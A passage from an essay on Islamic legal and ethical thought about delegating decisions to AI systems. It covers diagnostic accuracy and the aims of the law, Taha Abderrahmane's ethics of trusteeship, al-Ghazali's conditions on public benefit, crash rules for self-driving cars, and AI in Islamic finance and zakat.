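| The software is more accurate | 100 missed | 60 missed | Software |
| The software is less accurate, but patients get worse while they wait for a doctor | 100 missed and 60 found too late | 150 missed | Software |

If the software misses 50 more patients than the doctors do, its speed cannot make up for the missed diagnoses. If it misses 40 fewer, requiring a doctor's decision leaves 40 more people undiagnosed, so the duty to preserve life favours using the software. If 60 people become untreatable while they wait, faster diagnosis also saves lives and no longer counts as only an enhancement.

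A missed disease harms the patient whether a doctor or a program missed it, so the maxim about preventing harm does not by itself require a doctor to make the diagnosis. The clinic should choose whichever option does less harm.

Recent evidence makes the reversal more than hypothetical. AbuTaleb and colleagues mention in their appendix a study in which OpenAI's o1-preview outperformed physicians at diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a larger gap. In a study published in *Science* in October 2026, the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for general physicians who could consult textbooks and the internet.

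The test imitates how a doctor diagnoses a patient. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced it, turning 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters. The doctor or machine chooses which questions to ask and which tests to order, and decides when to commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model answers from the case file. According to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), MAI-DxO simulates a panel of clinical experts and revises its hypotheses as results arrive.

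Journals publish cases like these because they are unusual, so a general physician's low score on them is not very surprising. The researchers also used cases from emergency departments, which are closer to a hospital's daily work. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system scored 80% on these cases and the physicians scored 47%.

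These results come from a simulation in which the physicians worked individually, without specialist colleagues, and the researchers did not measure whether any patient would have recovered. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will interact with the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'. A jurist who takes the condition about facts seriously could reasonably tell a hospital to wait for those results before letting the system decide alone, but could no longer presume that the doctor is safer. If the study confirms the gap, the principle that Raquib and colleagues apply would count against leaving such diagnoses to a general physician working without the system.

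A doctor who uses the system may do better than the doctor or the system alone. In that case, the duty to preserve life would require keeping the doctor involved as long as the doctor's corrections helped more patients than they harmed.

### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

AbuTaleb and colleagues require religious rulings to have an accountable author. This requirement would still apply however much the software improved, because someone must be able to defend the reasoning behind a ruling about God's law. It is harder to apply to medicine, where a biopsy can confirm a diagnosis even if nobody can explain how the machine reached it.

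But a diagnosis does not settle what to do next. Sharif Kaf Al-Ghazal, a plastic surgeon in Bradford and a former president of the British Islamic Medical Association, asks whether a machine's prognosis could ever override human deliberation about withdrawing life support. He suggests that AI systems flag end-of-life decisions for human review. Even if a program predicts with near certainty that a patient will never wake, the family and doctors must still work out what they owe that patient. A program could weigh the aims of the law and recommend an answer, but it would then be applying religious law to one person's circumstances, which AbuTaleb and colleagues reserve for scholars. Their method gives humans a more secure role in this decision than in any other made in a hospital.

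Raquib and colleagues give another reason, based on character. They point out that nobody knows for certain whether self-driving cars will reduce accidents, and argue that the number of accidents is not all that matters. Driving can teach people responsibility and empathy. If a society hands driving to machines, it may prevent deaths on the road, but the same ill-tempered people may still cause deaths elsewhere. They would place virtues like responsibility and empathy under religion, as part of purifying the self.

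This reason does not depend on how well the machine performs, but by their own ranking it matters little compared with saving lives. People can learn patience in other ways, and a patient should not have to accept a higher risk of death so that a doctor can become wiser.

Loss of skill is a more practical concern. AbuTaleb and colleagues worry that pupils who rely on AI will stop thinking for themselves, and a hospital could have the same worry about doctors, who have to take over when the system fails. That is a good reason to keep doctors in practice, but they could practise by diagnosing patients alongside the software, without having the final word.

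The most ambitious approach would make human judgement one of the goods that the law protects. AbuTaleb and colleagues describe a level of aims, each specific to one field of activity, between the five general aims and particular rules. For generative AI they suggest, as an example, that systems should support human moral reasoning and not replace it. If jurists accepted this aim, a machine's greater accuracy would no longer be enough to justify giving it a decision, because replacing a person's judgement would count as a loss even when the results improved.

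But they do not derive this aim from anything. Jurists drew the classical aims from accepted rules, so someone deriving this one the same way would have to find accepted rules that protect a person's exercise of judgement even when it is worse than an AI system's. A jurist would also have to rank the new aim against the others, and the preservation of life would probably take priority over it in medical diagnosis.

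### Elastic ranks and the scholars who apply them

A critic could object that the aims and ranks can be used to support opposite conclusions. Raquib and colleagues treat efficient diagnosis as an enhancement and are wary of it. Al-Ghazal connects accurate diagnosis with the preservation of life and compares people who resist AI to someone who insists on a horse and carriage after the invention of the car. Both appeal to the same aim, as do writers who would let algorithms decide for the sake of public benefit, whom a later section discusses.

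Sometimes a single aim counts both for and against a technology. Raquib and colleagues observe that predictive policing, in which software directs police to likely crimes, could protect life but may also lead officers to arrest or injure more people of colour. AbuTaleb and colleagues leave facial recognition undecided. The list of aims also keeps growing, as scholars have added justice, freedom and honour as well as dignity. Raquib once charted the human goods that fall under each of the five aims, but she and her co-authors say that her chart is not an agreed list.

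This is awkward for them, since they reject utilitarian calculation partly because they think the result always carries the calculator's bias. They answer that an Islamic scholar judges consequences by whether they preserve the five aims, not by personal ideas of harm and benefit. This gives scholars fixed categories for weighing consequences, but it doesn't settle what belongs in each category or how much it counts.

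The ranks rule out some conclusions. For example, anyone who accepts them cannot put a hospital's convenience above patients' lives. They also turn some moral disagreements into factual ones. If two jurists agree that diagnosis concerns life, they only have to resolve their disagreement about error rates, which a good trial can settle.

AbuTaleb and colleagues also reply that nobody should apply the method alone. Their warning to non-specialists extends to specialists, who should not use it without wider scholarly context. They want jurists to work with experts in computer science, law and philosophy, and they propose that seminaries publish and regularly update a prioritized list of open questions about AI. Working together would help, because a group is less likely than a single author to settle on an eccentric ranking, and a physician in the group would know whether a week's delay in diagnosis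 is an inconvenience or a danger.

Working together does not remove the elasticity, because equally learned scholars can rank the same goods differently. When they judge whether software may issue fatwas, they also have a stake in the outcome, since their own authority is one of the things they are weighing. A panel could reduce both problems by publishing its ranking before it sees the test results and stating what evidence would change its mind. Raquib and colleagues come close to this on diagnosis, where their objection no longer applies if the machine is no more dangerous than the doctor. AbuTaleb and colleagues name no level of accuracy at which software could issue fatwas, and presumably none would satisfy them, because they require an author who can answer to God for the ruling.

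## Taha Abderrahmane's ethics of trusteeship and his critique of technical mastery

The Moroccan philosopher Taha Abderrahmane (born 1944) is more concerned with the people who want a machine, and what they think they are allowed to do to the world, than with the machine's effects. Scholars who weigh benefits and harms focus on those effects, asking what the machine will do to patients, pupils or borrowers. Taha bases his ethics on the trust of Qur'an 33:72 and calls this ethics *i'timaniyya*, from the same Arabic root as amanah. English-speaking scholars usually translate the term as the "trusteeship paradigm".

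Taha Abderrahmane, often called Taha, taught philosophy and logic in Rabat until 2005. He belongs to the Boutchichiyya, a Sufi order whose members follow Islam's mystical path under a spiritual guide. He writes mostly in Arabic and invents much of his own vocabulary, so English-language readers depend on books about his work, such as Wael Hallaq's *Reforming Modernity* (2019) and the essay collection *Islamic Ethics and the Trusteeship Paradigm* (Hashas and al-Khatib, 2020).

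In *The Question of Ethics* (2000), Taha argues that ethics, not reason, makes people human, and that ethics comes from religion. If he is right, a program that reasons better than people does not take away what makes them human. In *Ce que la machine révèle de l'homme*, Mbay (2026) treats human dignity as an amanah and similarly argues that people will save it by taking responsibility for what their intelligence serves, not by proving that they are cleverer than machines.

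### Trustees and owners

In his chapter of the collection, Hashas explains that Taha ties people to God through three ideas from the Qur'an:

- *Testimony.* In 7:172, human beings acknowledge God as their Lord before their life on earth begins.
- *Trust.* In 33:72 they freely accept a responsibility, which Taha takes to cover the earth and everything on it. (A later section looks at how commentators read the verse.)
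- *Purification*, or *tazkiya*. In 2:151 God sends a messenger to purify people, and Taha derives from this a discipline of restraining one's own desires.

Eva Kepplinger, another contributor, reports that Taha sees people as stewards of the world rather than its owners. As trustees, they are like someone minding a horse that a neighbour has left on deposit. The owner may sell the horse, lend it or work it hard, but the person minding it needs permission to do any of these things and has to give it back.

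Taha describes two ways a keeper can fail. He can betray the trust, which is *khiyana* (treason), or take hold of what belongs to someone else, which is *hiyaza* (possession). Possession need not involve cruelty, since a man who refuses to return a horse left in his care has taken possession of it even if he feeds it well. Taha thinks modern people have betrayed their original pact with God and now consume without limit instead of sharing.

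He sees a kind of self-worship behind this, in which people come to believe that they need nothing beyond themselves, or become tyrants. In *The Spirit of Religion* (2012), he accuses secular politicians of seeking *tasayyud*, or mastery, through democratic procedure, and Islamists of seeking it through religious law.

### How technique turns the world into means

Taha's critique of technology begins with how modern researchers seek knowledge. Drawing on *The Question of Ethics*, Hallaq explains that they observe a thing, look for structures and quantities in it, and use these to derive further results. They lose sight of whatever they cannot calculate, including the thing's relations with everything around it, which give it its full meaning. They then use what remains as a means to some other object, which they then treat as a means as well. Hallaq calls the outcome "the sovereignty of technique".

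This way of knowing suits an owner, who mainly wants to know what a field will yield and how to increase it. A trustee also has to know whom the field is for and who else depends on it. Hallaq connects technique with the crowning of man as the highest lord among beings, and with the view, which Taha attributes to modern Europe, that "what can be done shall be done". Hospital managers share that view if they buy software to rank emergency patients simply because it exists. The software may score a man's age and blood pressure but leave out the fact that his disabled mother is alone at home without him.

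A nurse with a paper form can also overlook the mother, and people have calculated in order to obey God. Abdelnour (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Islamic Theology of Technology*, points out that al-Khwarizmi, the ninth-century mathematician who gave his name to the algorithm, developed his work to serve Qur'anic inheritance law. His calculations helped heirs get the shares that God had assigned them. Taha's charge therefore holds against people who treat whatever they cannot measure as if it did not exist, but not against measurement itself.

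Hallaq disagrees with part of Taha's diagnosis. Taha calls the modern West a "civilization of speech", in which words dominate deeds. Hallaq replies that it is above all a civilization of action, as its colonies showed, and that the talk mostly served to justify what people were already doing. He preserves Taha's phrase by distinguishing *fi'l*, any action at all, from *'amal*, the repeated practice that shapes a person's character. This distinction helps explain how the staff of an AI company that publishes ethical principles and ignores them can do a great deal without any of it training them to live by those principles.

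### Self-discipline in place of mastery

Taha instead proposes *'amal* of this kind. According to Kepplinger, he wants people to take God as the witness of everything they do. This awareness leads to *haya'*, or decency, which he considers the highest virtue. They model their conduct on God's names, such as the Merciful, and work on themselves until love for creation replaces the hunger for power. Taha hopes society will improve as they do.

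He thinks they need the help of a *murabbi*, an educator who looks after their spiritual development and helps to solve social problems. In the same collection, Hicham El Makki applies the idea to digital media, where the educator guides people through a world full of technology. El Makki also describes a "trusteeship contract" that Taha would put in place of the social contract, the agreement among citizens on which many Western philosophers base political authority.

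Taha's requirement of an educator is a weak point, because someone who shapes other people's consciences has great power over them, and others would have to notice if he began to enjoy that power. Kepplinger compares Taha with al-Shatibi, a fourteenth-century jurist famous for his work on the aims of the law, who also wanted people to master their appetites but did not require such a guide. Hashas admires Taha but finds the discipline too demanding for everyone in a society to adopt.

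### Taha and his readers on AI

Taha has said little about AI. His closest work on the subject is the second volume of his trilogy *Din al-Haya'*, on the ethical challenges of media and communication technology, which he published in 2017, five years before ChatGPT appeared. El Makki finds this work innovative but often too abstract to engage with, and notes that it omits some media theories that are widespread in the English-speaking world.

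Other writers have connected Taha Abderrahmane's ethics to AI. Raquib and colleagues draw on him in their work on the aims of Islamic law. Amaliah, a media platform for Muslim women, reports a more ambitious attempt by Ali, Bouzoubaa, Gelli, Hamzi and Khan (2025), who use his framework to argue that legal reasoning alone cannot address the ethics of AI. They object that jurists developed the aims and maxims of the law to solve legal problems, not ethical ones. In their place, they describe three covenants, which make people responsible towards God, knowledge and creation. They believe AI's ethical problems call for a change of worldview, but they also want practical strategies for governing AI.

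Such a change would affect how people describe the technology. Ibrahim and others call AI a tool and conclude that its users are responsible. *AI systems at the test of Revelation* rejects the idea that technology is merely a neutral instrument. It starts from Qur'an 2:29, the verse on which jurists also base the presumption that new things are lawful. The two positions are compatible if "tool" means only that a machine cannot sin. A lending program is not guilty of anything, but its designers may have built in the assumption that a borrower is only a source of income.

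### Keeping control and still betraying the trust

Many writers who start from amanah, the trust, want machines to stay under human authority. Taha's distinction leads to a different test, which is whether people act as trustees or as owners. Suppose a bank scraps its lending software and has an officer read every application to find borrowers desperate enough to accept the worst terms. A human makes every decision, but the bank fails this test because the officer treats the borrowers as property to exploit.

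Suppose a credit cooperative lets software approve small loans. Its managers limit what they earn from each loan, explain every refusal, and would switch the software off if they found it pushing families into debt. No person decides individual cases, but the managers may well be acting as trustees. They would still have to look for what the software cannot measure, as the bank's officer would.

Some arguments for human control sound like the attitude Taha criticizes. Kasule's argument from the rank of human beings includes the trust, so he is not defending ownership. But a listener who remembered only the rank could take the argument as permission to dominate.

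Rehman and Khalid, who also regard people as trustees, are closer to Taha. But their rule against letting machines replace moral leadership needs a further argument, because a trustee may hand over a task when that serves the owner. Someone minding a horse, for example, can send it to a better rider for exercise if the owner would agree. The distinction between trustee and owner is not enough to determine whether God would agree to a particular delegation.

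### The objection from the order of creation

A different objection concerns AI's place in the universe. According to The Week's *Artificial intelligence and being* (2026), God made creation as a *nizam*, an intended order, with a *mizan*, or balance. The philosopher Seyyed Hossein Nasr describes this order as a hierarchy of beings that rises towards God. On this view, AI inverts the hierarchy by subordinating it to computation. Digitization also cuts things off from the relations they stand in, a loss the article calls "ontological severance".

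The article also draws on the Malaysian philosopher Syed Muhammad Naquib al-Attas, who defines education as *ta'dib*, the instilling of *adab* (right conduct), and holds that nobody has true knowledge without it. On this view, a program may produce sensible answers but cannot have wisdom, because wisdom requires knowing one's place in the order of things.

Taha would partly agree, since he also complains that technique ignores a thing's relations with its surroundings. But he looks for the fault in people and expects them to correct it by changing themselves. On the cosmological view, good character is not enough, because even a humble and devout engineer who gives a language model authority over religious knowledge has raised it above its rank.

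This supports a firmer limit on delegation than Taha's ethics does, at least in religious learning, where the article warns that chains of interpretation could be reduced to pattern matching. Its implications for a bank are less clear, since loans rank low in any sacred hierarchy. The complaint about severance is also too broad, because it would apply to the paper ledgers that Muslim merchants kept for centuries, which also reduce a harvest to numbers.

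Yaqub Chaudhary, whose work Abdelnour summarizes, likewise warns that AI "artificialises" reality by reducing sacred truths to data. Yet he accepts some uses, such as tools for reciting the Qur'an, which suggests that the problem is people letting data replace something, not the conversion into data itself. Yusuf Çelik, whom Abdelnour also discusses, is more hopeful. He expects AI to surpass people in intelligence and power, but thinks human distinction lies in answering God's love through vulnerability, mercy and moral struggle.

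### A rule for the hospital, the bank and the ministry

In Hashas and al-Khatib's collection, Ramon Harvey argues that Taha's theory remains abstract, whereas the reformer Fazlur Rahman built a social ethics for practical needs. Suppose a hospital has to decide whether software may read chest scans without a radiologist. Taha's ethics would have its managers act as trustees, but one manager could sincerely approve the software on those grounds because it finds more tumours, while another could just as sincerely reject it.

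This is harder to fix because Taha rejects the jurists' ranking of necessities, needs and enhancements. He objects that they placed ethics among the enhancements, and he instead sorts values into spiritual values and "life-values". Someone who follows Taha therefore cannot use the classical ranking to put a patient's survival above a doctor's growth in character, and needs another way to decide between them.

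Purification is also hard to apply to a ministry, because it changes individuals and a ministry employs thousands of them, many without a spiritual guide and some without a religion. Hashas reports the view of the Jordanian philosopher Fahmi Jadaan that Taha's religious ethics does not suit complex societies whose members hold opposing moral views. Alhaj Saleh (2024), in *Critique of Taha Abderrahmane's Philosophy of Trustworthiness*, objects that Taha merges religion with politics. Citizens who lose a benefit need grounds for appeal, and they can hardly cite an official's lack of spiritual purification before a tribunal.

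Idrissi's *From Ego-Politics to Rūḥ-Politics* (2026) defends Taha against the suspicion that inner work leaves the world as it is. In Idrissi's reading, Taha refuses to separate purification from outward struggle. This answers the charge of passivity, but it still doesn't give the ministry a rule.

Taha intended trusteeship to work alongside rules. He distinguishes three levels of reason. *Abstract* reason explains things from evidence and disregards revelation. *Guided* reason follows Islamic law, seeks benefit and avoids harm. *Supported* reason looks for the inner meaning and purpose of an act, and includes the other two. A hospital could therefore use a clinical trial and jurists' weighing of benefit and harm to decide whether doctors or software should read its scans. Its managers would then use Taha's ethics to consider what no trial measures, such as why they want the software, who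 benefits from the hours it saves, and whether they would give it up if it became both profitable and harmful.

His ethics can also produce definite demands. In an essay on Gaza, Poljarević draws on it to condemn the diffusion of responsibility, which obscures who is committing atrocities. Someone applying the same idea to automation could require the hospital, before the software reads its first scan, to name a person who will answer for it, so that the supplier, engineers and managers cannot blame one another. An inspector could check whether the hospital had done so. But the hospital could comply without having a radiologist read the scans, so Taha's defenders would still need the jurists to tell them whether a person has to make the diagnosis.

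## Public benefit as a reason to let algorithms decide

Jurists offer the hospital more guidance than Taha does. When no text settles a question, many of them permit whatever serves the aims of the law. They call such a benefit *maslahah mursala*, or unattested benefit, because no particular verse, hadith or established ruling specifically supports it. This doctrine is the best classical argument for letting a machine decide. No verse requires a human to read a chest scan. If software finds tumours that radiologists miss, using it serves the law's aim of protecting life, and a jurist who forbids the hospital to rely on it lets patients die to uphold a requirement he cannot find in revelation.

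The argument from public benefit works only if benefit alone can settle a matter. Classical jurists disagreed about whether it can, and tested their views on cases in which someone has to die.

### The captives and the ship

Al-Ghazali (d. 1111) worked out the doctrine more systematically than anyone before him. *Al-Maslahah (Public Interest) With Special Reference to al-Imam al-Ghazali* (Laludin and Ali, 2006) explains that by benefit he meant preserving the law's five aims, not benefit as people ordinarily measure it. He asked whether an established ruling supports a proposed benefit, and whether the benefit fits the purposes of the law as a whole. He rejected benefits that met neither test as lawmaking by whim. He thought an unattested benefit, which has no ruling behind it, could still be accepted if it fit those purposes, because jurists know the purposes from countless texts.

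His example is a battle. An enemy army advances behind a line of Muslim captives. If the defenders hold their fire, the army will conquer the country and kill everyone, including the captives. If they fire, they kill innocent people, which the law forbids. Al-Ghazali allowed them to fire on three conditions:

- *The interest is necessary.* If the enemy has shut itself up in a fortress with the captives, it cannot conquer anyone from there, and the defenders must not attack.
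- *The interest is certain.* Defenders who are not sure of winning may not fire.
- *The interest is universal.* The danger threatens the whole community and not just some of its members.

Passengers on a sinking ship may not throw one person overboard, even to save everyone else. Their case fails the last condition because the community would survive the loss of the ship. For the same reason, starving travellers may not kill and eat one of their companions. Elmahjub (2021) writes in *Islamic Jurisprudence as an Ethical Discourse* that al-Ghazali also condemned torturing a suspected thief for information.

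Al-Ghazali did not apply all three conditions to every benefit. He defended the punishment for drinking wine by arguing that a drunk person is likely to slander others, and he accepted puberty as the sign of maturity. Laludin and Ali point out that neither benefit is certain or universal, since not every drunk person slanders others and some adolescents are still immature after puberty. Al-Buti and Hussain Hasan, two modern scholars, argue that even necessity was a condition only in the case of the captives, where the benefit had to override the ban on killing the innocent.

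Laludin and Ali disagree about necessity. In *al-Mustasfa*, his last book on legal theory, al-Ghazali wrote that a need or an enhancement cannot support a ruling unless an established case backs it or it comes close to a necessity. In an earlier book, he had also accepted needs as support for a ruling.

This dispute matters to a bank whose software helps shopkeepers get credit. Such software usually serves a need, so on Laludin and Ali's reading of *al-Mustasfa*, the bank could not defend it as an unattested benefit. The bank could still use the software, because jurists presume that new things are lawful, but it could not cite al-Ghazali to override an objection.

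### Wider views of benefit

Al-Shatibi gave benefit a larger role. His examples of unattested benefit include gathering the Qur'an into one collection and levying taxes that no text mentions. He kept such reasoning out of worship, where people may not add to what God has prescribed. In dealings between people, he thought jurists should look for the reason behind a rule. *The Ninth Source*, a modern exposition of the doctrine, quotes his example that giving silver coins now for silver coins later is unlawful as a sale but lawful as a loan, because the loan does some good.

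According to Elmahjub, al-Shatibi also told jurists to consider the consequences of an act before ruling on it, and accepted sacrificing one life to save many. But he thought human intuition about what is good produced only whims, so a jurist had to learn from revelation what was valuable before trying to maximize it.

Al-Tufi, a Hanbali jurist who died in 1316, went furthest. He began with the hadith that forbids people to inflict harm or return it, and concluded that benefit takes priority even over a text or a consensus of scholars. He exempted acts of worship and quantities that revelation fixes, such as inheritance shares. A health ministry that followed al-Tufi could set aside a text that stood in the way of automated diagnosis. Elmahjub objects that al-Tufi gave no concrete example of a text that conflicts with benefit. *The Ninth Source* favours a broad use of benefit but denies that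 a definite benefit can contradict a text.

Modern jurists have followed all of these models. In *Maslaha in Contemporary Islamic Legal Theory* (2005), Opwis finds that the early reformers tended towards al-Tufi, while later jurists either took a view like al-Shatibi's or restricted benefit as al-Ghazali did. She attributes these choices partly to the jurists' education, position and historical setting. When an author permits an AI system because it serves maslahah, readers therefore need to know whose version he is using to understand his argument.

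### Which uses need the strict conditions

Al-Ghazali's conditions matter most where a use of AI would override a prohibition in the texts. Few uses would do this, and even fewer could also meet his conditions.

| Use of AI | Does it override a text? | Could it meet all three conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| Firing on an invading army that hides behind captives | Yes, the ban on killing the innocent | Yes, if the whole society would otherwise fall and firing is sure to prevent this |
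| Searching everyone's private messages for signs of an attack | Yes, Qur'an 49:12, which forbids spying | Only if the attack threatened the whole community and the search was sure to stop it |
| Steering a car into one person to save five | Yes, the ban on killing the innocent | No, because the community is not in danger |
| Reading chest scans without a doctor | No | Rarely, since it saves individual patients |
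| Approving small loans | No | No, since it usually serves a need |

The first two uses could be permitted only in an emergency, and the example of the fortress suggests that the permission would end when the emergency did. A government that let software search private messages during an invasion would have to switch it off afterwards. Even during the invasion, al-Ghazali's conditions would justify the search but not the use of software to carry it out. For that, the government would also have to show that people could not do the work in time.

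Software that reads scans or assesses loans has to meet only a looser standard. It does not have to save the whole community, because nobody is proposing to sacrifice an innocent person for it. Al-Shatibi would ask whether it serves the purposes of the law and does more good than harm, and a good trial could provide much of the evidence.

Machine learning systems have difficulty meeting a requirement of certainty because their outputs are probabilistic. A program may be right about 97 scans in 100 without anyone knowing which three it has misread. *AI, Brain Death Detection, and Islamic Law* (2026) suggests that jurists may need a doctrine of "computational *bayyina*", after the Arabic word for evidence that proves a claim. The doctrine would state when a probabilistic output is sufficient, how much weight it carries and which precautions must go with it. The paper also recommends that Islamic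 scholarly bodies set up standing committees with access to neurologists and machine-learning researchers, because most Islamic writing on brain death cites clinical criteria that doctors have since replaced.

Such a doctrine could start from al-Ghazali's own rulings. He accepted likelihood as a basis for the punishment for drinking but required certainty before anyone killed the captives. Jurists could likewise accept a known error rate in a program that recommends a second scan but require far more certainty from one that declares a patient dead.

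### Benefit as welfare and benefit as duty

Elmahjub, a legal scholar at Qatar University, asks whether jurists who appeal to benefit are utilitarians, who think the right act is the one that produces the most good. He finds that some come close. Fakhr al-Din al-Razi, who died in 1210, defined benefit as pleasure and harm as pain, and held that an act becomes obligatory if it does more good than harm. On this view, which gives strong classical support for automation, a hospital would have a duty to use diagnostic software that did more good than its doctors.

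It also matters what an AI system is supposed to maximize. Ibn Abd al-Salam agreed that people should weigh good against evil, but he ranked knowledge above bodily pleasure. A video service whose algorithm keeps viewers happily watching until three in the morning might satisfy al-Razi's definition, at least until they felt tired the next day, but it would rate poorly under Ibn Abd al-Salam's.

Other scholars have called al-Ghazali a utilitarian because of the captives, but Elmahjub reads him as saying that benefit means carrying out duties that come from revelation. Elmahjub concedes that al-Ghazali's reasoning about the captives considers consequences. But al-Ghazali treated the answer as open to judgement, and he refused to count lives on the ship. He allowed the defenders to fire in order to preserve the society, not to save the greater number of its members. Elmahjub therefore sees a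 conflict between two duties, to preserve the society and to spare the innocent.

This explains the ship example well, but it explains less well why the duty to society should win. That is probably because so much more would be lost if it did not. Al-Ghazali's position is perhaps easiest to describe as a duty that holds unless a whole society is about to perish. Hardly any decision in a bank or a hospital comes close to that, so his view works there as a firm prohibition.

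Elmahjub applies these two readings to AI in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Islamic Ethics* (2023), where he argues that ethical standards for the technology have been mainly Western and should draw on several traditions. On the welfare reading, Muslims can prioritize building the technical infrastructure for AI to maximize utility. On the duty reading, they can deny that utility calculations alone should decide what to do. He holds that Islamic jurisprudence supports both kinds of argument.

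The duty reading limits how people may be treated, but it does not by itself require a human to make the decision. A duty not to sacrifice the innocent, for example, applies equally to a surgeon and a program. A lending system that never looked at customers' private messages and always honoured the agreed terms could satisfy the duty reading without any human reading the applications. Anyone who wants to derive a requirement for a human decision-maker from this reading would have to show that exercising judgement in person is itself a duty. The welfare reading, by contrast, gives a reason to hand a decision to an algorithm whenever doing so improves the results, and to take it back when the results get worse.

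Raquib published a response, *Commentary on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Islamic Ethics* (2023), in the same issue of *Philosophy and Technology*, and Elmahjub replied to her. Their earlier papers differed on the role of character. Raquib and her co-authors called their approach virtue-based in 2022, and one of their reasons for caution about self-driving cars was what driving teaches people. Elmahjub had set virtue ethics aside in 2021 because the jurists he studied asked what a person should do, not what sort of person to be. On Raquib's approach, a system could be bad for the people who rely on it even if it raised welfare and violated nobody's rights, an objection that neither of Elmahjub's readings clearly accounts for.

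### Writing the rule for a crash

The programmer of a self-driving car has to choose between the two readings before the car leaves the factory. Elmahjub and Qadir (2023), in *How to program autonomous vehicle (AV) crash algorithms*, ask how such a car should respond when it cannot avoid a crash. Philosophers have debated this mostly in Western terms, although the passengers and pedestrians at risk will belong to many religions. Qadir, a computer scientist, was also one of Raquib's co-authors in 2022. He and Elmahjub find two views of how to preserve life in the works of classical jurists, one close to consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, and one close to deontology, which judges them by duties.

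The cases Elmahjub discussed in 2021 show what each vision could mean for a programmer. Suppose a car's brakes fail as it approaches five people on a crossing. It can miss them only by mounting the pavement, where it would kill one person.

A programmer who follows al-Shatibi would make the car estimate the deaths on each path and take the one with fewer, so it would swerve. The car would need sensors that can count people reliably at speed. The programmer would also have to decide how to compare injuries, for example whether a small risk of killing one person is worse than breaking the legs of six. Ibn Abd al-Salam said that the intensity of a harm counts as well as its presence, which is sensible but doesn't tell the programmer how much weight to give each harm.

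A programmer who follows al-Ghazali would treat the person on the pavement like the passenger on the ship, as an innocent whose death would save only a few others. The car would stay on course and brake as hard as it could, and the five might die. This rule is simpler to write and test. It also prevents a mistake possible under the other rule, where the car could kill someone on the pavement because it mistook a row of bins for five people.

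On al-Ghazali's view, the lack of any wish to kill would not be enough to excuse the swerve. The car would swerve to avoid five people, and the death on the pavement would be a side effect, while the passengers would deliberately push a man into the sea. That difference might make the swerve easier to justify. But the captives' deaths are also a side effect, since the defenders are fighting the army behind them, and al-Ghazali still imposed all three conditions.

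Defenders of counting lives have a better argument. When the programmer writes the rule, nobody knows who will be on the pavement. A pedestrian is more likely to be one of the five than the one, so everyone who walks near a road has a reason to prefer the rule that saves more lives. The number of people it saves over millions of journeys may also be fairly predictable. The rule therefore comes closer to being certain and universal than any single swerve does.

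Al-Ghazali would probably still have refused. By a universal interest he meant the survival of the community, and car crashes do not threaten that, however many people they kill. The same argument would support a standing rule that allows sacrificing a passenger on a sinking ship, since every future passenger would be safer under it. But he forbade that sacrifice and made no exception for a rule agreed beforehand. Al-Shatibi's followers can accept the argument much more easily.

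Whether a human has made the decision depends on how the engineers build the car. If they write a rule for cases like this one, as Kannike and Fahm recommend, people choose the principle, but the car applies it to the particular crash. The defenders who fire on the captives have to judge for themselves that the danger is real and that firing will work. The programmer has to leave such judgements to the car, which must detect whether the brakes have failed, count the people on the crossing and calculate whether it can reach the pavement in time.

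If the engineers instead train the car on recorded driving, they make less of the decision themselves. They choose the recordings, the measure of success and the tests, but it's possible that nobody has considered what the car will do about the person on the pavement. A transport ministry that wanted people to make that choice could require manufacturers to state their crash rule and show in simulations that the car follows it. Jurists could then at least examine the rule, which they cannot do with a driver's reflexes.

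### Permissions in finance and medicine

Most of the recent permissions concern less dramatic decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence in Islamic Finance*, Zulkepli, Harun and colleagues (2026) at Universiti Malaya in Kuala Lumpur conclude that AI can serve the aims of the law by making finance more transparent and just and by promoting public welfare. They treat AI as a *wasilah*, a means to an end. They describe many uses but seldom say who has the final word, so the last column here is based on what each system does.

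| Use | Benefit claimed | Does the system decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | People without a credit history can obtain finance | It can, if the bank acts on the score automatically |
| Robo-advice, meaning automated investment management | Savings stay in lawful investments and follow the market | Yes, when it rebalances a portfolio by itself |
| Screening contracts and messages | The bank notices interest and other breaches of Islamic law | No, it flags them |
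| Distributing *zakat*, the annual alms tax, and income from endowments | Money reaches the people it can help most | Not if it only suggests recipients |
| Research for religious rulings on finance | Scholars find texts and inconsistencies faster | No, scholars keep oversight |

Their clearest condition is that human scholars must continue to oversee rulings. For the other uses, they say institutions must deal with privacy violations, data misuse and decisions that nobody can explain. They also cite research suggesting that financial advice from AI may show religious bias. These conditions govern how a bank uses AI but do not set a general rule that an employee must approve each loan or investment.

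Zulkepli and colleagues quote al-Buti's tests for a benefit: how necessary it is, how many people it reaches and how certain it is. These are close to al-Ghazali's three conditions, but al-Buti uses them to grade a benefit rather than to exclude it. Algorithmic credit scoring does fairly well on reach. Conventional scoring turns away many Muslims who have never had a bank account, but a program can judge them by their utility payments, mobile phone use or social media behaviour.

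The case for certainty is weaker, because the study draws on legal texts and other scholars' papers and does not measure whether any bank's software brought in new borrowers. The benefit also conflicts somewhat with the conditions, since using the social media posts that might get a street trader her first loan can violate her privacy. A bank could begin with utility payments, which reveal less, and use posts only if it could show that they helped applicants it would otherwise refuse.

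Another worry is *gharar*, the excessive uncertainty that Islamic law prohibits in contracts. Zulkepli and colleagues report the concern that unpredictable AI decisions could introduce it into *murabaha*, in which a bank buys goods and resells them to the customer at a stated mark-up, and into *ijarah*, or leasing. The objection is weaker if software decides whether to offer a customer a murabaha and the price is fixed before she signs, because she knows exactly what she is agreeing to, even if nobody can explain why she got the offer. It is stronger if the software could change her payments afterwards, because she would not know what she was agreeing to, even if an officer had to approve each change.

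Arguments from public benefit carry less weight for zakat, because it is an act of worship and Qur'an 9:60 lists who may receive it. Even al-Tufi, who let benefit override texts elsewhere, exempted worship. Software may help a charity find poor households that its staff have overlooked, but it may not send zakat to a profitable start-up on the grounds that this would create more jobs. A charity could therefore let a program rank families within the permitted groups, provided that someone checked that it did not add other groups.

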